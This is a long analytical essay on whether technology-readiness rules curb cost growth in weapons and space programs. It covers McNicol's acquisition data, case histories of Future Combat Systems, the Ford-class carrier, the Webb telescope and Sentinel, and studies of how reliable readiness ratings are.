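If readiness matters, a tougher readiness rule should lower cost growth in later programs. McNicol's main study comes closest to testing this. It covers 156 programs that passed Milestone B, or its equivalent at the time, between fiscal 1965 and 2009 and finished by the end of 2016. Cost per weapon at least doubled in 14 of them and fell below the estimate in 28.

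He grouped the programs by the acquisition rules in force when they started development, and by whether defense money was scarce or plentiful at the time. He dated one period of plentiful money from the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 to the passage of a deficit-control law in 1985, and another from the attacks of September 11, 2001. The table gives the average growth in cost per weapon, with the number of programs in brackets.

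| Rules in force (fiscal years) | Started when money was scarce | Started when money was plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| First Pentagon-wide reviews (1965–1969) | 74 percent (16) | None |
| After the 1969 reforms (1970–1982) | 37 percent (49) | 13 percent (6) |
| Revised reviews (1983–1989) | 34 percent (11) | 20 percent (29) |
| Defense Acquisition Board (1990–1993, 2001–2009) | 40 percent (15) | 2 percent (11) |
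| 1990s acquisition reform (1994–2000) | 31 percent (19) | None |

The only rule change that seems to have made a difference came in July 1969, when David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, rewrote the review process on the principle of "fly before you buy". He added a phase before full development in which programs had to mature their critical technologies, which later became the phase between Milestones A and B. Among programs that started in years when budgets were tight, average cost growth fell from 74 to 37 percent.

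Packard made several changes at once, so maturing technology early may account for only part of the improvement. He also ruled out total package procurement, in which a company bid a fixed price to develop and produce a weapon that had not yet been designed. McNicol thinks the change in contracts alone explains a substantial part of the improvement. Three programs from the 1980s support his view. The Pentagon bought them on similar contracts after dropping the ban, and their costs per weapon grew by 57, 70 and 123 percent.

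The size of the improvement is also less certain than the averages suggest. McNicol describes his overall results as extremely strong, but in the direct comparison between the 1960s and the 1970s, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 on one test and 10 times in 100 on another. He found a clearer change in the extreme cases. Growth reached 134 percent in three of the 16 programs from the 1960s, but in only two of the 94 later programs that started in lean years. At thresholds of 50 or 100 percent, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

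McNicol found that the many rule changes after 1970 had no further effect on cost growth. Among programs that started in lean budget years, average cost growth in the later periods ranged only from 31 to 40 percent. A DefenceTalk summary of RAND's *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* reports no discernible trend in development cost growth since the 1970s and an average total overrun of 46 percent on completed programs.

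McNicol argues that Packard's process stayed essentially intact, so there was little change to detect. His data can't show whether the readiness scale helped. The Pentagon adopted the scale in 2001, and Congress wrote its technology requirement into law in 2006, so nearly all programs that started under either did so when money was plentiful. The sample includes only 11 programs from 2003 to 2009, with average cost growth of 2 percent. These are the ones that finished by 2016, and quick programs tend to overrun less.

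Budget conditions affected cost growth more, and more consistently, than acquisition rules did. Costs per weapon grew by an average of 42 percent in programs that started when money was scarce and 15 percent in those that started when it was plentiful. The gap appears in the Army, Navy and Air Force, and in both budget cycles. The usual explanation is that programs competing for scarce funds promise more capability at lower cost.

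Cost growth also depended on what happened to the budget after a program began. Leaving out the 1960s and the programs of the 1994–2000 reforms, McNicol found that costs grew by 15 percent in programs that started in lean years and finished before the budget recovered, and by 45 percent in similar programs that were still running when it recovered. Costs seem to grow when there is money to pay for the growth. In a lean period, a program in trouble may have to deliver a less capable weapon instead, which cost data alone won't show.

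This may help explain why researchers find readiness linked to delay more reliably than to cost. If the imaginary seeker fails in rain, the Army can stay within its budget by fielding a missile that works only in dry weather, but it cannot recover the months it spent trying to fix the seeker.

### Ambition, optimism and time

Several things could distort a comparison between mature and immature programs, including their budgets and their ambition. Ambition leads a program to use new technology and also makes the rest of its work harder.

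Kamp and Malalla's data show that the two groups do differ in this way. In a separate regression, each doubling of a program's research and development budget roughly halved its odds of meeting GAO's technology standard, with the other factors in the model held constant. Joint programs, and programs that depended on others outside their control, were also much less likely to meet the standard. These results support the suspicion that GAO's mature programs were partly just the simpler ones.

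An optimistic estimate distorts comparisons of cost growth because it raises the percentage without raising the final cost. Suppose two missiles each cost $1.5 billion to develop, but one program office had estimated $1.4 billion and the other $1 billion. The first missile shows cost growth of 7 percent and the second 50 percent. If the second office could be so optimistic only because nobody had yet built its missile's seeker, the immature technology made the estimate less accurate but did not make the missile more expensive.

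Costs can also grow because the buyer chooses a better weapon. In earlier work on budget cycles, the Institute for Defense Analyses warned that it might be mistaking the cost of later improvements for growth in the cost of the original weapon.

Researchers can try to control for these influences by adding variables to a regression, but some variables also remove part of the effect they want to measure. Longer programs have more cost growth, but immature technology is one reason programs run long. If a study compares only programs that took 12 years, it ignores any extra years that late technology may have added to some of them. McNicol avoided a similar problem by leaving contract types and other program features out of his analysis, because the rules he was studying had influenced them. He left out readiness for the same reason, so his results don't directly show its effect, though he lists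 it among the likely immediate causes of overruns.

Other popular explanations for overruns have also proved hard to confirm. One is concurrency, the practice of starting production before development is finished. CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, reviewed the evidence and found few studies, all of them inconclusive.

Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues, a group led from Purdue University, argue for analyzing technology maturity, design maturity, planned development time and complexity together, using both quantitative and qualitative evidence. Because there are so few programs, analysts may have to rely heavily on the qualitative evidence. A detailed history can show whether a late sensor delayed the rest of a weapon or was merely late at the same time, which a regression on a few dozen programs can't show.

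## Histories of four programs

The Army's Future Combat Systems, the Navy's Ford-class aircraft carrier, NASA's James Webb Space Telescope and the Air Force's Sentinel missile all passed a major gate and then cost far more than planned. All four are famous for their troubles, so they don't show how often programs go wrong, but the source of the trouble was different in each.

### Future Combat Systems

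In 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, set out to build a force that could fly to a war within days. The 70-ton Abrams tank was too heavy for that. The Army planned Future Combat Systems as a family of vehicles weighing about 20 tons, light enough for a C-130 transport aircraft, along with drones, robots and sensors. Vehicles that light can't carry a tank's armor, so the Army planned to rely on a network that would let crews find and hit the enemy before the enemy saw them. The vehicles' survival therefore depended on radios and software that engineers had yet to develop.

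According to Nextgov's *Future Combat pushed to next decade* (2003), Edward "Pete" Aldridge, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, signed the Milestone B decision for Future Combat Systems in May 2003, which began a development phase of nearly $15 billion. Less than a week earlier, the Pentagon had issued the instruction that made TRL 6 its minimum for Milestone B.

*Issues Facing the Army's Future Combat Systems Program*, a GAO report from that August, found that development had begun with more risk than Defense Department guidance recommended, and that many critical technologies were "significantly immature". People in the Pentagon already knew this. The Army was grading the program's components on the readiness scale, and GAO commended it for doing so.

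The Army justified the approval with a plan to raise the technologies to TRL 6 during development, before engineers settled the detailed designs. The Pentagon scheduled another review for November 2004 to check on progress. The Army wanted its first brigade in service by 2010, but GAO objected that this schedule left less time to develop a whole set of systems and their network than a single advanced weapon usually needs. Aldridge had in effect approved a plan to reach readiness after Milestone B, although the phase before Milestone B exists for that work.

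In July 2004 the Army restructured the program and delayed the first brigade to 2014. In early 2005 GAO found that one of the program's more than 50 technologies was mature. In 2006 it found that the program still lacked the knowledge it should have had before development began. By then the estimated cost was about $161 billion, 76 percent above the Army's first estimate. The projection in GAO (2007) was $163.7 billion.

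Immature technology explains only part of the increase. In the restructuring, the Army chose to bring back several systems it had postponed, which added cost. It took until about 2006 to agree on some 11,500 requirements for the system as a whole. Software had doubled in size since the first estimates, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2007), and the vehicles grew toward 30 tons as engineers added protection. These problems also made each other worse. For example, engineers couldn't settle a vehicle's weight until they knew how well its defenses against incoming rounds would work.

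Congress ordered a 2009 review to decide whether the program would continue. In March 2008, the program was about halfway through its schedule and budget, but GAO judged its demonstrated progress to be "well short" of the halfway point. According to Government Executive's *GAO* (2008), the auditors asked the defense secretary to set measurable criteria for the program to meet at the review. A year later, almost six years after the gate that had called for TRL 6, GAO was still publishing projections of when the critical technologies would reach that level.

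In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the vehicles, and in June the Pentagon ended the whole program, on which the Army had spent about $18 billion. The review did not decide the program's fate. Gates doubted that better information could make up for thin armor against the roadside bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan, an objection that did not depend on the technologies' readiness levels.

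The Army tried to save the pieces closest to service by giving them to ordinary infantry brigades. The pieces included ground sensors, a small drone, a small robot, a missile launcher and a kit that connected vehicles to the network. Much of the equipment did badly in tests, and by early 2011 the Pentagon had canceled most of it too, leaving little beyond the robot and a limited number of network kits.

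### The Ford-class aircraft carrier

A carrier stops a landing aircraft with a steel cable that catches the aircraft's tail hook. On older carriers, a hydraulic machine below deck absorbs the aircraft's energy. For the Ford class, the Navy chose the Advanced Arresting Gear, which uses an electric motor and water-filled turbines so that one machine can stop both heavy fighters and light drones. The Navy also chose electromagnetic catapults to replace steam ones, a new radar, and weapons elevators driven by magnetic motors instead of cables.

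The Navy had planned to introduce its new systems over several ships. In 2002 the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld decided to put them all on one ship, the Gerald R. Ford. The program passed Milestone B in 2004, but the Navy made the larger commitment in September 2008, when it signed the contract for detailed design and construction. From then on, a change to the arresting gear could mean reworking a ship already under construction.

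| Date | Arresting gear | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Enters full development | Design under way |
| September 2008 | Has not yet stopped an aircraft | Construction contract signed, with delivery due in September 2015 |
| By 2013 | Turbines fail in land tests and need a redesign | Under construction |
| March 2016 | Stops an aircraft for the first time, on land | Already late |
| May 2017 | Not yet used at sea | Delivered, 20 months late |
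| July 2017 | First landing at sea | In trials |
| 2021 | About 41 landings between failures, against a goal of 16,500 | Still not ready for a full deployment |

The gear can't have been above TRL 6 when the Navy signed the construction contract, because TRL 7 requires testing a prototype in operational conditions and no aircraft had yet landed using it. It may well have been lower, since the turbines later failed in the kind of full-scale land test that would have qualified it for TRL 6.

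In 2016, more than ten years after full development began, the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the Navy still hadn't proved the gear safe enough to test on a carrier. The gear's development cost had risen by about $570 million. The Navy considered going back to the older gear for the second ship but decided to keep the new gear.

Faults in the Ford's main turbine generators, a much less novel technology than the arresting gear, also held up delivery in 2016. The Navy's cost estimate for the ship rose from about $10.5 billion in its 2008 budget to about $13.3 billion. In 2013, GAO attributed the growth by then to the late technologies, as well as to material shortages at the shipyard and engineering problems.

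The Navy built full-scale test sites on land for the catapults and the arresting gear, but it did not set up a land test site for the elevators until after the ship had been delivered. None of the 11 weapons elevators was ready when the Navy accepted the ship, and the last did not enter service until December 2021. The land tests of the arresting gear were embarrassing and expensive, but they exposed the bad turbines before the ship went to sea.

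The second ship, the John F. Kennedy, has had the same problems. In its 2026 assessment, GAO reported that the Navy had delayed the ship's delivery by almost two years, to March 2027, because of continued trouble with an elevator subsystem and a landing subsystem. The ship's cost has risen by more than $1.5 billion since 2021. Officials told GAO that design changes during construction resulted partly from installing immature technologies. The Navy now plans to finish operational testing of the first ship in February 2028, more than ten years after its delivery, and any fault it finds may need fixing on several carriers.

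### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA matured the Webb telescope's critical technologies before the preliminary design review, as GAO had been asking other programs to do. The telescope was to work about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, too far for astronauts to repair it, with a folding 6.5-meter mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court. NASA listed ten critical technologies, including the mirror segments, the sunshield material, the infrared detectors and a cooler for one of the instruments. By January 2007, over a year before the review, it had brought all ten to TRL 6.

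NASA confirmed the project at key decision point C in July 2008. The table shows its estimated cost, including operations, and its launch date.

| Date | Estimated cost | Launch date | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | $4.96 billion | June 2014 | First baseline |
| September 2011 | $8.84 billion | October 2018 | Costs left out of the baseline, thin reserves, postponed work |
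| June 2018 | $9.66 billion | March 2021 | Workmanship errors, slow integration and testing |
| December 2021 | About the same | Launched December 25 | The pandemic and launch preparations |

About four-fifths of the cost growth came in the first step, before anyone had assembled the telescope. In 2010 an independent panel chaired by John Casani, a veteran NASA project manager, found that the engineering was generally good and blamed budgeting and management. The 2008 budget had left out some costs the project already knew about, and it held too little in reserve, especially in the early years.

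A thin reserve raises costs by forcing a project to postpone work. Suppose a project has $400 million of work planned for the year and a $20 million reserve, and a mirror supplier runs into a problem that costs $60 million to fix. The project has to postpone $40 million of other work to the next year while still paying the engineers who are waiting to do it. The panel estimated that postponed work on Webb ended up costing two to three times as much. At that rate, the $40 million of work would cost $80 million to $120 million, which would use up the next year's reserve before the year began.

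The second step came largely from problems during integration and testing. At Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, a technician cleaned thruster valves with the wrong solvent, and a wiring mistake sent too much voltage through the propulsion system's pressure sensors. The sunshield tore during practice folding and took longer to fold than planned. In 2018, fasteners came off its cover during a test that simulated launch noise.

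An independent board chaired by Thomas Young, a former aerospace executive, estimated that human errors of this kind had added about $600 million to the cost and a year and a half to the schedule. That sum accounts for most of the $830 million increase in 2018. The whole increase averages about $29 million for each month of the 29-month delay, because the team must still be paid while the spacecraft waits for repairs. The board also named excessive optimism, inexperience with sunshields and the complexity of the system as causes.

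Technology readiness had some bearing on these later problems. The instrument cooler was one of the ten technologies at TRL 6 in 2007, yet its flight version ran late for years and used up part of the schedule reserve. The near-infrared detectors, also on the list, began to degrade, and NASA had to replace them. A working test model at TRL 6 doesn't guarantee that a supplier can build the flight unit on time or that the unit will last in storage. But neither problem explains much of the doubling in cost.

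Webb unfolded in space without a serious fault and has worked better than NASA specified. NASA's careful preparation of the technology may have contributed to that success. But a readiness assessment evaluates whether a device can do its job, and Webb went over budget because it had too little money for known work and reserves, and because of loose screws.

### Sentinel and the Nunn-McCurdy law

In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the Sentinel missile's cost growth had exceeded a limit set by the Nunn-McCurdy law, which Congress passed in the early 1980s.

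The law applies to major defense acquisition programs and compares the inflation-adjusted cost per weapon with a baseline. The Pentagon checks both the total program cost per weapon and the purchase cost alone per weapon, and either can put a program in breach.

| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15 percent | 30 percent | The military service notifies Congress |
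| Critical | 25 percent | 50 percent | The Secretary of Defense ends the program or certifies that it should continue |

Congress added the limits on growth over the original baseline in January 2006, in the same act that created the technology certification at Milestone B. Until then a program could avoid the law's limits by resetting its baseline. If the imaginary Army missile starts at $1 million each and the Army resets the baseline to $1.2 million and then $1.4 million, a cost of $1.6 million is only 14 percent above the latest baseline but 60 percent above the first.

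After a critical breach, the law presumes that the program will end unless the Secretary certifies that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would meet the need, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that it has higher priority than the programs that will lose funding to pay for it, and that its managers can control costs. Since 2009 the Pentagon has also had to restructure any program that survives and withdraw its most recent milestone approval, so the program must pass that gate again.

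The cost per weapon also depends on how many the Pentagon buys, so a smaller order can cause a breach without any technical failure, and a larger one can hide an overrun. GAO reported in 2026 that the Ford class's unit cost had fallen because the Navy had added two ships to the plan, even though costs had risen for three ships already in development.

The Pentagon rarely cancels a program for breaching the Nunn-McCurdy limits on cost growth. GAO counted 74 significant and critical breaches by 47 programs between 1997 and 2009, and most of those programs continued.

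Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile kept in silos across the northern plains since the 1970s. The program plans to build 659 missiles, including those for development. The changeover also involves replacing more than 600 facilities in five states (Scanlon, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*). The program passed Milestone B in September 2020, with the first missiles due in service in 2029.

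By January 2024 the cost per Sentinel missile had grown by 37 percent. In July, after a review, the Pentagon estimated that a restructured program would cost about $141 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 baseline. William LaPlante, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, certified that Sentinel should continue but withdrew its Milestone B approval.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) gives a lower figure of more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion above the first estimate. That is also a rise of about 37 percent, so the figure seems to reflect the January notice rather than the July review.

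LaPlante attributed most of the growth to the ground system, including the silos, the launch centers and the work of converting them from Minuteman to Sentinel. In 2020 the Air Force had planned to reuse much of the old infrastructure, but it had not designed the ground system in enough detail to know whether that would work.

The Air Force eventually gave up on converting old missile sites for the Sentinel ICBM because of the cost and schedule risks, according to an official notice of October 9, 2026, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. The notice also states that a 2023 plan that relied on reusing 80 percent of the existing utility corridors is unachievable. Defense Daily's *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month* adds that Sentinel is larger than the missile it replaces. The Air Force may now buy land for 120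 silos (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*).

So a poor estimate of a large construction project was probably the main cause of the breach. A concrete silo is not a critical technology in the usual sense, and even perfect readiness grades for the missile would not have revealed that the old silos were unsuitable. The program's readiness assessments now cover slightly less of this kind of work, because in 2025 it cut its list of critical technologies from 18 to 15. Officials told GAO that they wanted the list to focus on technologies that still needed maturing rather than on large engineering efforts.

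Still, by January 2026, more than five years after Milestone B, only four of Sentinel's 15 critical technologies met GAO's standard for maturity. Probably no more than seven of the original 18 met it in 2020, even if the three that the program dropped were all mature. Several missile parts have had problems in ground tests that may require design changes. The program had written only about 18 percent of its software. It expects to prove most of the technologies in its first flights and in tests of the full system.

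These shortfalls may still raise costs, though they don't seem to have caused much of the growth recorded in 2024. GAO put its detailed analysis of the breach in a restricted report, so outsiders can't check the Pentagon's account of how much each cause contributed.

The Air Force has also changed its test plan so that it can learn sooner. It had planned to launch the first test missile from a silo in March 2028. Now the first five will fly from an above-ground pad, starting in 2027, and the first silo launch will follow in 2030. Stassis (2026) reported in September that crews had assembled an inert missile upright, in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*. Northrop Grumman announced in early December that the Air Force had approved flight tests for 2027, according to Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР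 Sentinel*.

Officials told GAO that they aimed to restart development in December 2026 and field the Sentinel missile in the early 2030s. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) also reported that the Air Force expected a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year. In the autumn, however, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures weren't ready.

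The environmental study of the new silo sites is due to finish in spring 2028. If the Air Force keeps to its December date, it will set a second cost baseline more than a year before it knows where all the silos can go. That would repeat part of the mistake of 2020, although the Air Force now knows it has to build new silos.

### Three programs that ended in 2025 and 2026

Three programs in GAO's 2026 assessment reported an actual or pending termination, and each had spent at least five years in development. GAO attributed all three terminations to long delays from development problems that the programs couldn't overcome, although the services also gave other reasons.

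The Army ended the M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle with a large gun for infantry units, after more than seven years of development. It did so under an April 2025 order to stop buying obsolete, ineffective or redundant equipment. The vehicle used a good deal of proven hardware, but it was too heavy for most of the bridges at Fort Campbell, one of the bases due to receive it. Officials expect ending the contracts to cost $65 million. A readiness gate would have given little reason to stop the program, since the main problem was that the Army had asked for a vehicle that didn't suit its users.

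The Navy based the Constellation-class frigate on an Italian warship already in service, which made the design seem like a safe choice. To meet its own requirements, the Navy then changed the design far more than it had expected. It had committed more than $3.4 billion to build six ships before completing the basic and functional design, which fixes the layout of the ship and its main systems.

Three years after construction began, the functional design was only 87 percent complete. The ship had also become more than 1,100 metric tons heavier than first estimated. In November 2025 the Navy cut the program from 20 ships to two, and those two are under review.

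The Navy described the cut as a strategic shift and a way to get ships sooner, while GAO called it the predictable result of a flawed strategy. A design's readiness level doesn't carry over to an upgraded version, so the Italian ship's record was weak evidence that such a heavily altered version was ready. The Navy now wants to base its next frigate on a Coast Guard cutter and leave the hull unchanged.

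The Next Generation Operational Control System, or OCX, was the new ground control system for GPS satellites. According to GAO, the Space Force terminated it in April 2026 because it had little confidence that the program could deliver enough capability in time. The service will upgrade the existing ground system instead, so satellites already in orbit can't use some of their most advanced functions.

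OCX was mostly a software project. It had a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach in 2016, but the Pentagon certified that it should continue, and it ran for almost ten more years. In 2019 GAO found that the program was failing to act on feedback from the system's future operators, so the list of unresolved issues kept growing.

### Would a stricter gate have changed the decisions?

The answer differs for each of the four main programs.

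| Program | Readiness at the gate | Main sources of cost growth | Would a strict readiness rule have stopped it at the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Combat Systems | Many technologies well below TRL 6 | Immature technology, unsettled requirements, software, added scope | Yes, even at TRL 6 |
| Ford-class carrier | Arresting gear at TRL 6 or lower at the construction contract | Late technology, shipyard problems | Probably, or it would have changed the equipment |
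| James Webb Space Telescope | All ten technologies at TRL 6 | Unrealistic budget, thin reserves, workmanship | No |
| Sentinel | Probably fewer than half of its technologies at TRL 7 | Ground facilities and a poor estimate of their cost | Yes at TRL 7, but for a different reason from the one that caused the breach |

The Pentagon didn't need a stricter rule for Future Combat Systems, because the guidance in force already called for TRL 6. An official who followed it would have sent the Army back to mature its technology. The Army might then have returned with a smaller program, or with the same 20-ton vehicles two or three years later. By then, the damage roadside bombs were doing to light vehicles in Iraq would have given the official the evidence that later persuaded Gates. A delay can help even if the technology doesn't improve, because circumstances may change before the money is committed.

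The Navy couldn't have put off building a carrier for long, because it had to replace the aging Enterprise. If the arresting gear had been required to stop an aircraft on land before the Navy signed the construction contract, the signing would have waited until 2016, eight years later than it happened. The Navy would almost certainly have put the older gear on the first ship instead and kept developing the new one ashore. The ship would have lost some of its intended advantages and might have needed an expensive refit later. Using the older gear would have removed one source of delay, but not the faulty generators.

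Requiring TRL 7 for the carrier would have been unreasonable, because engineers need a carrier to test the equipment at sea. The Navy could have run full-scale tests on land before 2008 if it had paid for them early enough, and those tests would have caught the turbine failures.

Webb would have passed any readiness gate that NASA could fairly apply. A tougher budget review might have helped. Since 2009, the year after Webb passed its gate, NASA has generally expected large projects to hold enough money and time for a 70 percent chance of meeting both their cost and their schedule. A realistic budget in 2008 would have been much larger, and NASA might not have confirmed the telescope at that price.

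Sentinel is the most difficult case. A TRL 7 rule would probably have stopped it in 2020, and the Air Force could have used the extra time to inspect its silos and design the ground system. But it could equally have spent those years testing rocket motors and guidance computers, and passed the gate with the same mistaken plan for the silos. A design review would have been more likely than a technology review to find the problem.

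These are guesses, since a history records only the decision officials made. A delayed program might have cost less, run into a different problem, or lost its funding to a rival. Auditors who know the outcome can also more easily tell which of the many warning signs mattered.

No official ended any of these programs by refusing to approve it at a milestone. Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled Future Combat Systems through the budget, a few months before the review that Congress had ordered. In 2011 a House subcommittee voted to end Webb's funding, but Congress restored it and capped the cost of development. Senior officials decided to end the Booker, the frigate and OCX later, after the government had spent billions of dollars on them.

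Of the four programs, Sentinel came closest to being stopped by a gate, because it lost its Milestone B approval under the breach law. But the Pentagon has let work continue while the program prepares to seek that approval again. Because Congress has since repealed the technology certification requirement, Sentinel could return to full development with most of its critical technologies still immature.

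## Tests of how reliable the ratings are

Almost all the evidence linking immature technology to overruns and delays relies on readiness ratings accepted without checking. GAO's yearly audits mostly used the ratings that program offices reported, and the statistical studies averaged ratings or inferred them from milestones. If two engineers reading the same test report would rate a technology differently, or if averaging the levels makes no sense, some of those results are weaker than they look.

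In *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015) asked 19 people who use the scale at work what goes wrong with it. The interviewees worked at NASA, the defense contractor Raytheon, the oil company BP, the aircraft maker Bombardier, the heavy equipment maker John Deere, the power systems company Alstom, and Google (as hardware engineers). The researchers sorted the complaints into 15 problems. Seven concerned the complexity of systems, six concerned planning and reviews, and two concerned whether the grades were valid.

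Interviews with 19 people can uncover problems but can't show which ones matter most, so Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) ran a larger survey for *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*. They sent a questionnaire to about 5,370 members of a professional society for systems engineers and posted it in online groups. Of the 190 responses, 113 were complete enough to use in ranking the problems. Each respondent saw 15 sets of five problems and picked the most and least critical in each set. Every problem appeared five times, so its score for one person could run from −5 to +5.

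| Rank of 15 | Problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Levels grade parts separately, with no guidance on integrating them | 1.83 |
| 2 | Levels do not grade the interfaces between parts | 1.47 |
| 3 | Unclear how to regrade a proven system after a change | 1.30 |
| 4 | No measure of the whole system's maturity | 0.88 |
| 6 | Imprecise definitions | 0.35 |
| 9 | Subjective grading | 0.15 |
| 15 | No good way to display the grades | −2.67 |

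The top four problems all concern whole systems. That may be partly because the respondents were systems engineers, whose job is to fit parts together. Auditors might have ranked subjective grading much higher.

Respondents disagreed about how critical a problem subjective grading is. They picked it as the most critical problem 123 times and as the least critical 106 times, while random choices would have produced about 113 of each. Its ninth place therefore doesn't mean that users think it unimportant, and Tomaschek and colleagues warned against reading anything into the order of the middle ranks.

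### How two graders can disagree

Graders have to use their own judgment because the definitions use words such as "demonstration" and "validation" without specifying how many tests a technology must pass, or whether a test should reproduce normal use or the worst conditions expected. Suppose the imaginary Army missile's seeker finds its target in seven of ten trials in a rain chamber. One reviewer might accept that as a demonstration in a relevant environment and rate the seeker TRL 6. Another might want heavier rain, or ten successes out of ten, and leave it at TRL 5.

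A risk manager at Bombardier told Olechowski and colleagues that reviewers there who have read the same definition still disagree about what it requires, with one asking for a physical test and another thinking a simulation will do. Alstom's divisions use at least three versions of the scale, so the same number can mean different things within one company.

Engineers also disagree about how changes affect a grade. Under NASA's systems engineering handbook, a unit stays at TRL 9 only if it flies in an identical configuration and environment. If the identical unit goes into a different configuration, the handbook's flowchart drops it to TRL 5. Under Mankins's rule, however, an upgrade restarts at whatever level is appropriate. NASA staff told the interviewers that they were still considering whether replacing one small part of a TRL 9 vehicle lowers the whole vehicle's grade.

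The solar array on Hughes's HS-702 satellite, one of the two successes in GAO's 1999 audit, had a good rating but developed serious problems in orbit. *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design* (Fahimian and Behdinan, 2017) reports that the satellites launched from late 1999 to 2001 lost power because of problems with the array, and that insurance claims on six of them came to $1.04 billion. Hughes had tested the cells on the ground and flown them on an earlier satellite, but neither test seems to have reproduced all the conditions the finished array would face. GAO's comparison covered the cost of developing the array, not how well it worked afterward.

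One way to test the scale's reliability would be to give several assessors the same test reports and count how often they choose the same level. In 2015 Olechowski and colleagues still listed the repeatability of ratings as a subject for future research. According to *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, a pilot study aimed at university technology transfer, ratings on NASA's scale probably vary from one assessor to another, and the scale has not been thoroughly validated. It is not clear how often assessors disagree or by how many levels.

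A few researchers have tried using software to assign readiness levels automatically from a technology's documents. This would make the ratings repeatable, but software trained on past human ratings would also reproduce any mistakes in them.

### Programs that grade themselves

Developers often know a complex technology best, so organizations sometimes have to let them grade their own work. Olechowski and colleagues listed reasons such a grade may be too high, including optimism, competition for money, a wish to avoid scrutiny and the effort already spent. An engineering manager at John Deere said that when the company uses readiness levels to choose between technologies, whoever favors one "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else".

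Outside reviewers have several times judged weapon technology less favorably than the programs developing it did. GAO disputed the Army's view of its Crusader artillery system, and an Army research center found the BAT submunition's newer navigation unit unready. These cases can't show how biased the programs' ratings are, because reviewers publicize disagreements more than agreements. In 2019, a Navy team checked two contractors' assessments of their own jammer technology and agreed that it was ready.

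If overrating is common, GAO's yearly audits probably understated the difference in overruns between mature and immature programs. A program that claims TRL 7 for a radar that is at TRL 5 is counted as mature, and its overruns raise the mature group's average. Hindsight can bias the grades the other way, as it may have in the 1999 audit.

A program can also look more ready by leaving a technology off its list of critical technologies, as the Navy did with several on its Columbia class submarines. In GAO's yearly audits, omitting one immature sensor could move a program into the mature group.

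Oil companies avoid the problem by grading everything. A BP project had more than 500 graded components, and a consultant described spreadsheets that included every nut and bolt. This takes a lot of work and can make the few risky parts hard to spot among hundreds of safe ones. Raytheon uses a list of critical technologies and requires its teams to look for new ones whenever a design change introduces new subsystems or methods. That seems a better compromise for a large weapon program, provided the people who check the list don't work for the program.

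Independent assessment has changed some decisions, including the choice of BAT's navigation unit and the launch date of the Marines' amphibious vehicle. At BP, a project needs a written report and 15 signatures, some from independent verifiers, to pass a gate with a technology below the required level.

The evidence that formal assessments improve programs overall is weaker. Olechowski and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Azizian and others that found no significant correlation between conducting a formal readiness assessment and either system quality or program performance. That result doesn't separate independent assessments from those a program conducts itself, so the argument for outside assessors still rests on individual cases.

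### Why averaging levels can mislead

Even if every assessor agreed, it would not be valid to average readiness levels or to claim that a technology at TRL 8 is four times as mature as one at TRL 2. The levels form an ordinal scale, like finishing places in a race, which show the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Fahimian and Behdinan point out that letters could replace the nine numbers with no loss of information.

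The time needed to move from one TRL to the next varied widely among aeronautics projects in a 1999 NASA report. A seal made from a fiber preform took 1.5 years to go from TRL 3 to TRL 4 and six years to go from TRL 5 to TRL 6. A thermal barrier took about five months for the first step and ten weeks for the second.

The uneven steps can change which of two systems looks more mature. Suppose missile A has a motor at TRL 6 and a seeker at TRL 3, while missile B has both parts at TRL 5. The table compares the missiles by their average level and by the average number of years the two NASA projects took to get from TRL 1 to those levels.

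| How the levels are spaced | Missile A (TRL 6 and 3) | Missile B (TRL 5 and 5) | More mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 4.5 | 5 | B |
| Like the thermal barrier | 1.35 years | 1.7 years | B |
| Like the fiber seal | 7 years | 5.5 years | A |

Both missiles are the same in every row. With the fiber seal's spacing between levels, reaching TRL 6 counts enough to outweigh the immature seeker, but with the thermal barrier's spacing it hardly counts. Averaging the levels assumes that the steps between them are equal, and they weren't in either project.

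Milestone rules avoid this problem because they only compare a level with a minimum. Checking whether every critical technology has reached TRL 6, or counting how many have not, works regardless of the distances between levels. The problem is more likely to affect statistical studies that average levels. Dubos and colleagues, for example, calculated a cost-weighted average TRL for each of 28 NASA programs before drawing their curve of delays.

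Fahimian and Behdinan cite an earlier analysis by Lee and Thomas of what appear to be the same 28 programs. Lee and Thomas compared each program's average readiness level with its delay, without grouping the programs first, and the average explained only 26 percent of the variation in delay. Fahimian and Behdinan attribute this weak relationship to doing arithmetic on ordinal numbers. That may be part of the reason, but programs that started at the same level also had very different delays, and changing the numerical spacing between levels would not remove most of that variation.

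### Attempts to measure the steps

In 2009 Edmund Conrow tried to work out how far apart the levels are in maturity. He used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare options two at a time. Experts estimate, for example, how many times more mature a technology is at TRL 7 than at TRL 5, and a calculation turns these ratios into a set of weights. Conrow got a coefficient between 0 and 1 for each of the nine levels, and fitted a curve through them so that analysts could use the coefficients in calculations.

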